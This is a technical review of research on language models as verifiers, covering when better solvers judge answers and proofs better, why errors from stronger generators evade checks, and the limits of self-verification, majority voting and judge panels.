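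Models can do worse than guessing when one wrong option is plausible. In one problem from FOLIO, a set of logic exercises, the premises say that platypuses are mammals without teeth, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The expected answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B, as the verifier, answered "no", which is true of real platypuses, and rejected a correct candidate.

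### When better solvers are better verifiers

Zhou and colleagues plotted each verifier's balanced accuracy against its pass rate on the same group of problems, a measure of its solving ability. Averaged over all problems, balanced accuracy rises roughly linearly with solving ability in mathematics and knowledge, but the shape of the relationship differs at each level of difficulty.

On medium problems, with average pass rates of 0.4 to 0.5, a verifier's accuracy in judging answers rises steadily with its ability to solve problems, with a correlation above 0.9. On easy problems, with pass rates of 0.8 to 0.9, accuracy also rises steadily until the verifier solves about 90% of them, after which small gains in solving go with large gains in judging. On hard mathematics problems, with pass rates of 0.1 to 0.3, accuracy improves at first and then levels off near 65%. On hard knowledge problems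 it stays flat, and on hard language-reasoning problems it has no meaningful relationship with solving ability.

The steep part of the curve on easy problems arises partly because pass rates there are too close to the maximum to show differences in ability. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracies differ by about ten points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the ability to notice subtle errors in someone else's work, which solving the problem doesn't test.

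The plateau on hard problems is more surprising. On mathematics problems with pass rates of 0.2 to 0.3, Qwen3-32B solves about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both have a balanced accuracy of around 70%. If a verifier judged open-ended answers only by comparing them with its own, its balanced accuracy would be about (1 + q)/2, where q is the share of problems it solves. That gives 80% for Qwen3-32B and 70% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen3-32B solves more of these problems but seems to judge answers to them no better. Zhou and colleagues propose that a verifier's verdicts become reliable only once it solves a high enough share of the problems, and that no model in the study does so on hard ones. This fits the data, but it describes the plateau more than it explains it.

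Each curve is based on only 15 verifiers, so the boundaries between the three patterns are rough. Zhou and colleagues did not rerun this part with Qwen3-235B, and difficulty is relative to the models of 2024 and early 2025. For a stronger generation of models, many of the hard problems would be of medium difficulty, where solving ability predicts judging ability well. A model's overall benchmark score poorly predicts how it will judge problems near the limit of its ability.

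### Checking a proof

When a problem has a final answer, a verifier can judge a solution correctly without understanding it. If the verifier computes 34 and the candidate solution gives 42, it can reject the candidate without finding the mistake. It can't do this with a proof, because the problem usually states the conclusion and every candidate reaches it. Writing its own proof also helps the verifier less, since a valid candidate may take a completely different route. The verifier has to check whether each step follows and decide how much detail a proof needs, which competent mathematicians can disagree about.

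Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested newer models on university mathematics. In one part of the benchmark, models prove 245 statements, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. In the other, they judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had checked from beginning to end. The experts separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. The researchers deliberately kept proofs on which a 35-billion-parameter model gave inconsistent verdicts, so models would probably misjudge ordinary proofs less often.

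The benchmark has both kinds of task for 31 of the qualifying-exam problems, so Kong and colleagues could compare how well 11 model configurations prove statements with how well they judge 91 proofs of the same statements. They scored judging by the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates. A model got full credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified the errors the experts had found.

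| Measure of judging | Rank correlation with proof-writing score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.214 |
| Rejecting invalid proofs, with the right reasons | 0.784 |
| Accepting valid proofs | −0.492 |

The better provers caught more errors but also tended to reject more valid proofs, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall score. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 58, but GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of valid proofs, while Gemini accepted 99% and missed many more errors. The correlation between proving ability and overall score was 0.214. With only eleven configurations, two of which are GPT-5.5 at different effort settings, the true relationship could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. The link between proving ability and rejecting invalid proofs is much more certain.

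Even that link has a clear exception on the full set of 888 proofs. The next table counts whether the verdict was right, regardless of the reasons. The last column is TPR/FPR, the multiplier from Bayes' rule.

| Model | Undergraduate proof-writing score | TPR | FPR | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 79% | 27% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96% | 62% | 1.6 |
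| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78% | 29% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94% | 51% | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 83% | 33% | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95% | 61% | 1.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 proves almost three times as many undergraduate statements as gpt-oss-120b, but their verdicts are about equally informative. If half of the proofs submitted to a verifier are valid, a proof that GPT-5.5 accepts is valid about 75% of the time, against about 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. For a system that can keep drawing proofs until the verifier accepts one, GPT-5.5 is therefore the better choice despite its many false rejections. (These are averages over proofs that the researchers chose for being hard to judge, so they shouldn't be applied to a particular problem.)

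#### Strictness and the definition of a valid proof

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues classify 94 of those rejections as over-strict. The model faulted proofs for omitting conventional steps, using an equivalent formulation, or making unimportant choices of notation. These rejections have little to do with the verifier failing to solve the problem, which was the leading explanation for false rejections of final answers.

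The verification prompt may have encouraged this, since it tells the model to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it and to judge conservatively where a step is plausible but under-justified. The benchmark counts a proof as correct only if the experts found neither a fatal nor a recoverable error. A verifier therefore has to reject a proof for a minor slip that the experts recorded, but accept one with an omission they considered normal.

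*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier's verdicts depend heavily on its prompt. Six models, each tested with three prompts, judged proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had graded. With a prompt that called for strict step-by-step evaluation, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. This prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27%. A ranking of verifiers under a single prompt therefore reflects both how well each model detects errors and how it responds to that prompt.

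#### Flawed proofs that verifiers accept

Naik and colleagues' comparison of small and large models supports the link between a verifier's ability and how well it catches errors. The four smaller open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The overall gap was modest, with mean balanced accuracy ranging from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models also changed their verdict more often when asked about the same proof again.

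Naik and colleagues describe two ways a verifier can accept a flawed proof. It may repeat the faulty step in its own explanation and approve it, or it may fill in a missing argument without noticing that the proof omitted it. In the second case, the verifier's ability to solve the problem can make it less likely to report the gap.

GPT-5.5 has a similar weakness. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted in tests by Kong and colleagues, 51 contained an unjustified logical leap. Such leaps accounted for only 13 of the 94 failures when it wrote proofs itself, so avoiding this error appears to be a different skill from finding it in another's proof. Its own proofs more often failed because it tried to prove the wrong thing.

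Verifiers may also accept a false claim because they don't know enough to dispute it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that a standard judge caught the errors in 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs. The proofs it missed presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form, in areas unfamiliar to the model. A stricter system that had to verify every step failed to confirm 3 of the 11 valid proofs. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest a limit to what a better prompt can do.

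Short of that limit, a verifier can improve substantially without becoming a better solver. Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls to the same model, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the frontier models. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, then accepted a proof only if all eight runs of the model approved it. On 94 held-out proofs, its overall score rose from 61.5 to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The trained system also receives a reference solution, so it may do less well on problems that nobody has solved.

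On such open problems, valid solutions are rare, so a verifier can achieve high accuracy by rejecting everything. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore proposes a different objective for scientific discovery, which is to keep false rejections below a small fixed limit and, within that limit, reject as many invalid candidates as possible. Experts review only what the verifier passes, so they can spend time catching a false acceptance but never see a valid proof that the verifier rejected. For that purpose, a lenient verifier such as Gemini 3.1 Pro could be more useful than GPT-5.5, even though its acceptances are less informative.

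## Why are the errors of stronger generators harder to detect?

A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) also depends on which model wrote the wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models judge one another's solutions, nearly every verifier accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions from strong generators than from weak ones. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B.

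The true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, changed much less. It was above 70% for most pairs of models and approached 100% for the strongest generators. Qwen2.5-72B accepts 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. Since the TPR can't exceed 100%, its acceptance of a Qwen3-32B solution multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by at most 1/0.83, or 1.2. For a solution by Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 3.1.

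Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison would mix the generator's effect with that of problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the FPR only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, using one randomly chosen wrong solution per generator for each problem. They averaged the results over eight such random selections. The pattern held in all three domains, under two other verification prompts, and for the much larger Qwen3-235B on mathematics. It also appeared with the two reasoning models they tested as verifiers, though apparently in a milder form.

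Mistakes in the answer key inflate the FPR most for strong generators, even when the problems are matched. If the reference answer is wrong, a strong generator's correct solution is counted as an error, and accepting it counts as a false acceptance. A weak generator's solution to the same problem is more likely to be wrong. However, such mistakes would have to be very common to explain a rise of 51 points.

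### Mistakes carried through consistently

In one MATH-500 problem, Paul and Jesse each choose a random number from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose an odd prime, which covers 26 of the 36 outcomes, so the answer is 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added all their probabilities, including those for an odd sum, and concluded that an even sum is certain. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, pointed out the contradiction and calculated the correct answer, 13/18. GPT-4o overlooked the case where both choose 2 but made no other mistake, and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer and repeated the solution's false claim that both numbers must be odd.

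Qwen2.5-72B could evidently solve the problem, and comparing GPT-4o's answer with its own would have exposed the error. Instead it followed GPT-4o's argument step by step. This may partly explain why verifiers accept far more wrong answers than we would expect if they only compared answers with their own.

Zhou and colleagues propose that the example is typical. They suggest that weak generators make surface errors that are easy to spot, while strong generators make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and a missing final answer. The share with such errors fell as the generators became more capable.

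This supports the first half of the explanation, that strong generators make fewer obvious errors, but it doesn't establish that verifiers accept their solutions for that reason. A more direct test would compare how often verifiers accept a single generator's wrong solutions with and without surface errors. GPT-4.1-mini may also miss more errors in well-organized solutions, just as the verifiers do, which would exaggerate the trend.

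### False positives in code

Software tests only run a program, so a convincing explanation can't influence them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how often such tests accept wrong programs from models of different ability. They used short Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, with the few tests supplied for each task as the verifier. A program counted as correct if it passed the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests.

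One task, for example, asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code model, wrote a program that also cuts off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contain only whole numbers, so the program passes them, but it fails an extended test with decimals.

Stroebl and colleagues sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, and found that the accepted programs of weaker models were wrong more often. The share of accepted programs that were wrong fell almost linearly as the model's single-attempt accuracy rose, and this relationship was more pronounced on tasks with poor tests.

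Iyengar reanalysed the data and seems to have found the opposite. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between ability and false positive rate was 0.97. On MBPP, it was 0.95 across ten models. The false positive rate also rose with ability among the three generators tested on CodeContests.

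Iyengar calls this a replication, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is the FPR as defined here. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. Both results can be true because stronger generators write far fewer wrong programs.

Suppose a weak generator and a strong one each write 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct program. The weak generator has a pass rate of 20% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, while the strong one has a pass rate of 90% and an FPR of 30%.

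| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 40 | 30 |
| FPR | 5% | 30% |
| Wrong share of accepted | 17% | 3% |

The false positive rate is six times higher for the strong generator than for the weak one. But the weak generator writes four wrong programs for every correct one, while the strong generator writes one for every nine correct ones, or 36 times fewer wrong programs per correct one. The verifier therefore accepts six times fewer wrong programs per correct one from the strong generator.

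How far an accepted program can be trusted depends on the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and by that measure the strong generator is much safer. The FPR is useful for judging how much the tests contribute. Passing them multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 20 for the weak generator but by only 3.3 for the strong one.

The assumption that the tests accept every correct program matches the experiment, because Stroebl and colleagues excluded 14 HumanEval+ tasks and 29 MBPP+ tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones.

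#### Why tests accept more errors from strong generators

Weak generators presumably write many programs that crash or mishandle ordinary inputs, and these fail almost any test. A strong generator's mistakes may more often involve unusual inputs that the original tests leave out. This would be the programming equivalent of having fewer surface errors, but neither paper tests it directly. Stroebl and colleagues examined only ten accepted wrong programs by hand, and found logical errors, mishandled edge cases and code too slow for large inputs.

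The mix of tasks may also contribute. A strong generator writes wrong programs for fewer tasks, and those may be the ones with poor tests. Iyengar does not report matching tasks the way Zhou and colleagues matched problems.

Faulty extended tests could inflate the effect on MBPP, because correct programs that fail them count as wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and strong generators write more correct programs. The benchmark's creators removed 21 broken tasks from MBPP+, and Stroebl and colleagues excluded another 28 on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a bug in comparing large numbers. Iyengar lists all 399 MBPP tasks in the data, so the analysis may include the faulty ones. HumanEval has a milder problem, because some tasks don't specify how to handle edge cases such as an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues expect this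 to affect weak and strong models similarly but did not check.

Wrong programs that a verifier accepts can still differ detectably from correct ones. When Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules on naming, line length or comments, the accepted wrong programs broke the rules more often than correct programs did. A verifier that examines the code could use these violations to detect errors, but it might also reject correct programs for poor style.

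### When a weaker generator can never catch up

Stroebl and colleagues show that the accuracy ceiling can prevent a weak model from matching a strong one, however many samples it draws. This happens when the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the weak model's precision after verification. In the example above, the weak generator's limit is 83%, while the strong one is right 90% of the time without any verifier.

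How good would the tests have to be for the weak generator to catch up? Let p be its pass rate and P the strong generator's. The verifier has to raise the weak generator's odds of being correct to at least those of the strong one:

TPR/FPR ≥ [P/(1 − P)] / [p/(1 − p)]

For the weak generator to match the strong one's 90% accuracy, the tests must raise the odds that its selected program is correct from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. They could therefore accept at most 2.8% of its wrong programs. At a false positive rate of 2%, the weak generator's accuracy could reach at most 93%, and it would need 15 samples to outperform a single attempt by the strong one.

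Stroebl and colleagues averaged precision over tasks on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and found that many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The estimates are less certain for the weakest models, because on some tasks none of their programs passed the original tests. Cohere's Command Light had many such tasks, even after 1,000 attempts at each. For these tasks, Stroebl and colleagues give an upper bound by assuming that any accepted program would be correct, and a lower bound by assuming that it would be wrong.

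The limit can't be seen when the same tests are used both to select and to grade the programs, as they were for SWE-bench Lite. In 99.6% of cases, 20 samples from the weak generator in the example include a program that passes the original tests, but only 83% of the programs the generator submits are correct.

A weaker model's filtered solutions can match a stronger model's accuracy much more easily when the two models are close in ability. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues measured a pass rate of 93.8% for Qwen3-4B and 95.2% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o filtered Qwen3-4B's solutions, their accuracy rose to 95.4%. If these averages described a single problem, the filter would have to multiply the odds of a correct solution by only about 1.3 to match GPT-4o's pass rate. However, this method still requires the stronger model, because GPT-4o was the verifier.

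### Changing the threshold for each generator

The user of a reward model can adjust its acceptance threshold for a new generator. Iyengar tested the effect of this on 19 reward models, using MATH-500 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted a larger share of the 70B model's wrong answers than of the 8B model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce.

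Iyengar concludes that the stronger generator's whole distribution of scores is shifted upwards. Suppose a reward model gives every solution by the stronger generator an extra 0.1, right or wrong. A threshold of 0.5 then accepts more of both its correct and its wrong solutions, and raising the threshold to 0.6 restores both acceptance rates. The two generators have the same ROC curve, but the fixed threshold corresponds to a more lenient point on it for the stronger generator.

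In that case, the stronger generator's errors are no harder to tell from its correct answers. The evidence covers only two models from one family and one set of problems, and it counts how many reward models changed in each direction, not how much they changed. The comparison also uses a single TPR, which gives little information about the very highest scores, on which best-of-n selection depends.

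A similar shift could explain part of the result for language-model verifiers, whose TPR was already too high to rise much. Suppose a verifier bases its verdicts on a hidden score that is normally distributed, with equal spread for correct and wrong solutions. If it accepts 85% of correct solutions and 32% of wrong ones, becoming lenient enough to accept 83% of the wrong ones would raise its TPR only to 99%. The large change in FPR and small change in TPR that Zhou and colleagues report could therefore come from greater leniency, a real loss of discrimination, or both. Researchers can't tell which from accept-or-reject verdicts, but they could instead record the probability a verifier assigns to the verdict "Correct" and choose a threshold for each generator.

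The HumanEval tests accept every correct program from every generator, so a higher false positive rate can only mean that they are worse at telling wrong programs from correct ones. The tests have no threshold to adjust.

### Reusing a verifier after an upgrade

Developers often replace a generator but keep the verifier, and error rates measured on the old generator may then be badly wrong for the new one. In the programming example, a developer who upgrades from the weak to the strong generator and assumes that the FPR is still 5% would expect 0.6% of accepted programs to be wrong, but the actual share is 3.2%. That is lower than the old generator's 17% but almost six times the forecast.

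Upgrading the generator can even make accepted answers less reliable. If the TPR stays the same, this happens whenever the FPR grows by a larger factor than the generator's odds of being correct. For Qwen2.5-72B, the FPR rose from 32% to 83%, a factor of 2.6. At that factor, if the old generator solves a problem 20% of the time, the new one must solve it at least 39% of the time to keep accepted answers as reliable. A loss of reliability is most likely on hard problems, where the new generator may be only slightly better.

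Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier again whenever the generator changes. If the verifier is a reward model, the developer can use the new labels to reset its threshold. If it is a set of software tests, the developer can add more, preferably aimed at the new generator's mistakes.

A system that submits the top-scoring candidate has no threshold to reset. A uniform shift in scores doesn't change its choice if all the candidates come from one generator. But if the system pools candidates from an old and a new generator, the shift can rank the new generator's wrong answers above the old generator's correct ones.

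Measuring the FPR also takes more labelled samples as generators improve, because the FPR is estimated from wrong answers and stronger generators produce fewer of them. In the example, a hundred samples from the weak generator contain about 80 wrong programs, while a hundred from the strong one contain about ten. If the tests accept three of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR runs from roughly 7% to 65%.

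## What is lost when the verifier resembles the generator, or other verifiers?

Some verifiers can detect wrong answers that others miss, and the least useful verifier is one that makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose a generator gets a problem right 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer another 40% of the time, and spreads the rest over many other answers. A verifier solves the problem itself and accepts a candidate if the two answers match. If the verifier is the same model, it accepts correct candidates 40% of the time and the common wrong answer just as often, so only half of the answers it accepts are correct. If the verifier is instead a different model that also solves the problem 40% of the time but gives that wrong answer only 5% of the time, 89% of the answers it accepts are correct.

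*When Does Verification Pay Off?* examines this effect with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine datasets, which cover school and competition mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and generated puzzles such as Sudoku. The main comparison uses 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. All 21 are post-trained, meaning they were trained to follow instructions or reason after their initial training on large amounts of text. Each model judges its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

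### Does verifier gain predict real improvements?

The study compares these pairings by verifier gain, which is precision minus pass rate. To test this measure, the researchers ran rejection sampling with the three smallest models of each family, in all 144 combinations of generator and verifier. The generator drew up to ten candidates per problem and stopped when the verifier accepted one. If the verifier rejected all ten, the system submitted the last. The predicted gains correlated with the measured ones. The correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the measure assumes unlimited attempts.

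A strong correlation means that verifier gain ranks the pairs well, but the predicted gains may still be too large. The study calculates precision over a whole dataset, where easy problems supply most of the accepted solutions, whereas rejection sampling submits one answer per problem. Suppose two problems have pass rates of 90% and 10%, and a verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% on both. The pooled precision is 82%, which gives a verifier gain of 32 points. Rejection sampling would be right 98% of the time on the easy problem and 33% on the hard one, an average gain of only 15 points. The other 17 points come from the verifier accepting more solutions to the easy problem, which doesn't help someone who needs one answer to each.

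### Judging its own solutions and those of other models

Models that are better at solving problems accept a larger share of their own wrong solutions. They also accept a larger share of wrong solutions from other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Verifier gain is largest when models verify solutions from other families and smallest when they verify their own, where better solvers gain no more than weaker ones. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families in the study, self-verification adds almost nothing.

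A verifier's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because accuracy rises with solving ability in all three pairings. A model that solves 90% of problems can accept all of its own solutions and still be 90% accurate as a verifier, even though the verification produces no gain.

Part of this pattern would appear even if models were no worse at detecting their own errors than other models' errors. In self-verification, a better verifier is also a better generator, and stronger generators' errors are harder for nearly every verifier to detect. When a model judges other families, the set of generators stays much the same however capable the verifier is. For the strongest models, generators outside their own family are also weaker on average, so the solutions they judge contain more obvious errors and leave more room for improvement. A cleaner test would compare a model's verdicts on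 its own solutions with an equally capable model's verdicts on the same solutions, using a second model from another family, but the study's averages don't isolate that comparison.

Its family labels are also only a rough guide to similarity. The DeepSeek models it uses are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model, yet they count as a different family from Qwen. The base versions of each model, which have had no post-training, also count as a different family.

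#### Measuring similarity directly

The researchers therefore also measured similarity from the models' solutions. They converted each solution to a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity between two models' solutions to the same problems. Across 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own. Verifier gain clearly fell as similarity rose in cross-family pairs, but the gains in same-family pairs were too small to show much of a trend.

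Two strong models may write similar solutions simply because both are usually right, so this analysis could still fail to separate similarity from strength. A second measure reduces this problem by taking the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text and subtracting the average across all verifiers. This removes most of the differences between generators, and the FPR still rose with similarity both within and across families. Differences between verifiers remain, since a lenient verifier might also assign unusually high probabilities to other models' text. The evidence suggests that similarity itself raises the FPR, but the size of the effect at equal strength is unknown.

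#### The effect of post-training

The base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 show a similar pattern. Post-training improved solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it made models reject fewer of their own correct solutions but accept more of their wrong ones, and the gain from self-verification fell. The gain from verifying other families' solutions rose, especially for Qwen3. Post-training used the same reinforcement learning method, GRPO, in both families, so other methods might have different effects.

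### Do newer models already check their own work?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* proposes that Qwen3 and DeepSeek gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving a problem. The researchers searched each solution for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

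The explanation makes sense arithmetically. Suppose a model's first attempts are right for 60 of 100 problems, and its check accepts every correct solution and catches 30 of the 40 errors. Used as a separate step, the check raises precision from 60% to 86% (60 of 70), a gain of 26 points. If the model instead runs the check while solving and corrects the 30 errors it catches, it gets 90 problems right. Repeating the check then has no effect, because it misses all 10 remaining errors. The FPR has risen from 25% to 100% and the verifier gain has fallen to zero, even though more answers are correct.

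The evidence that this happens is much weaker. A single "wait" counts as a check, whether or not it changed the answer, and long solutions have more chances to contain one. Each group also has only two families, and they differ in ability and training as well as in how often they use these phrases. A direct test would stop a model from checking its work while it solves a problem, then measure whether a separate check becomes useful again.

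Models may also treat an error differently when it appears in their own output. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites Tsui's finding that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they came from outside. Such an effect probably explains little of why self-verification is weak here, because the verification prompt describes every solution as a student's answer. A model could identify a solution as its own only from the content or style.

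### Why an earlier study found that self-verification improves with scale

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Mind the Gap*. They drew 128 solutions to each problem from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, had the same model score each solution, and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the high-scoring ones. On GSM8K and MATH, when the model reasoned before scoring, this gain grew with pre-training compute.

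This trend holds for the relative gain, which is the gain divided by the largest improvement the model could still make. Song and colleagues calculate it for each problem and then average across problems. The absolute gain in accuracy shows no clear trend, as the results for Qwen2 on GSM8K illustrate.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
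| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Relative gain can grow even when a model accepts more of its own errors. Suppose two models each accept all of their correct solutions. The weaker model has a pass rate of 50% and accepts 80% of its wrong solutions, so filtering raises its accuracy by 5.6 points, or 11% of the possible 50. The stronger model has a pass rate of 90% and accepts 85% of its wrong solutions. It gains only 1.4 points, but that is 14% of the possible 10. Verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* is an absolute measure, so it would be lower for the stronger model, while the relative measure used by Song and colleagues would be higher.

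The two studies also tested different models. When Song and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on models trained to follow instructions, the trend disappeared for Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 but remained for Llama 2, where they had only three models. In the later study, the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained something from self-verification, while the newer reasoning models gained almost nothing.

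Song and colleagues also found that a larger verifier gave a larger gain when the generator was fixed, and a larger generator gave a smaller gain when the verifier was fixed. When a model checks itself, a larger model is both a larger generator and a larger verifier, so whether self-verification improves or declines with size depends on which effect is stronger.

### When does a majority vote help?

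A developer who can't find a verifier with different weaknesses might ask several verifiers and follow the majority. Asking a single verifier repeatedly may add little. When Song and colleagues collected 64 verdicts from Qwen1.5 models on each solution, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time for most solutions.

Iyengar derives the exact condition under which voting raises the precision that a system approaches with many samples. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false positive rates with one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates when the majority of k calls must accept. Precision depends on the ratio of the two rates, so voting raises it only if

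Tₖ/T₁ > Fₖ/F₁

Voting helps only if it multiplies correct acceptances by more than it multiplies wrong ones. A majority vote makes a candidate's usual verdict more likely. For example, the majority of three independent calls accepts a candidate about 90% of the time if a single call accepts it 80% of the time, and about 10% of the time if a single call accepts it 20% of the time.

Suppose a verifier accepts each correct candidate 95% of the time. It always rejects 60% of the wrong candidates and accepts each of the other 40%, which are more convincing, 80% of the time, so its FPR is 32%. Taking the majority of three votes raises the TPR from 95% to 99%, a factor of 1.05, and the FPR from 32% to 36%, a factor of 1.12. At a pass rate of 50%, precision falls from 75% to 73%. If the verifier accepted correct candidates only 80% of the time, precision would stay the same despite the higher FPR,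 because voting would multiply both rates by 1.12.

Iyengar tested the condition with eight LLM judges and candidates from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, so nine calls always used at least one judge more than once.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Wrong acceptances | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
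| Average precision per problem | about 72% either way | 57% to 64% |
| Accuracy of submitted answers, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote only made their acceptance more certain. Using nine calls lowered the achievable precision on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, more of the false acceptances came from a minority of judges, whom the others could outvote, and precision rose on 86% of the problems. The improvement in accuracy grew from 1.2 points with 4 candidates to 4.8 points with 64.

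Predicting the benefit of more calls requires knowing how the judges' errors vary between problems. Iyengar's model predicted a 10-point improvement with 64 candidates, twice the actual improvement, when it used average error rates for all GPQA problems. It predicted 4.6 points when it used the judges' measured verdicts on the candidates for each problem in a pilot sample.

Extra calls also leave less of the budget for drawing candidates. When each call used as much of the budget as a new candidate, always making nine calls gave accuracy on GPQA 3.8 points below the best use of the same budget, and always making one call gave accuracy 2.6 points below it. On MATH-500, always making one call was within 0.1 points of the best.

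### How many independent opinions does a panel provide?

A panel of judges helps less when its members' errors are more correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated that nine models from seven families provide about as much information as two independent judges. In the main experiment, the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

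For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation, φ, was 0.39, so the formula, which comes from survey statistics, gives 9/4.13, or 2.2. This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the actual panel's. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

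The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time; with independent errors, that figure would be about 0.02%. Two more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and the independent-error estimate on any dataset. A third, which weights judges by how their errors correlate, closed about 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

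Some of these shared errors may reflect doubtful labels, because a third of the sentence pairs were those on which the annotators disagreed most. On these pairs, the judges could have agreed on a reasonable answer that a narrow majority of annotators rejected. But the effective number was still 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. It was 2.0 on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

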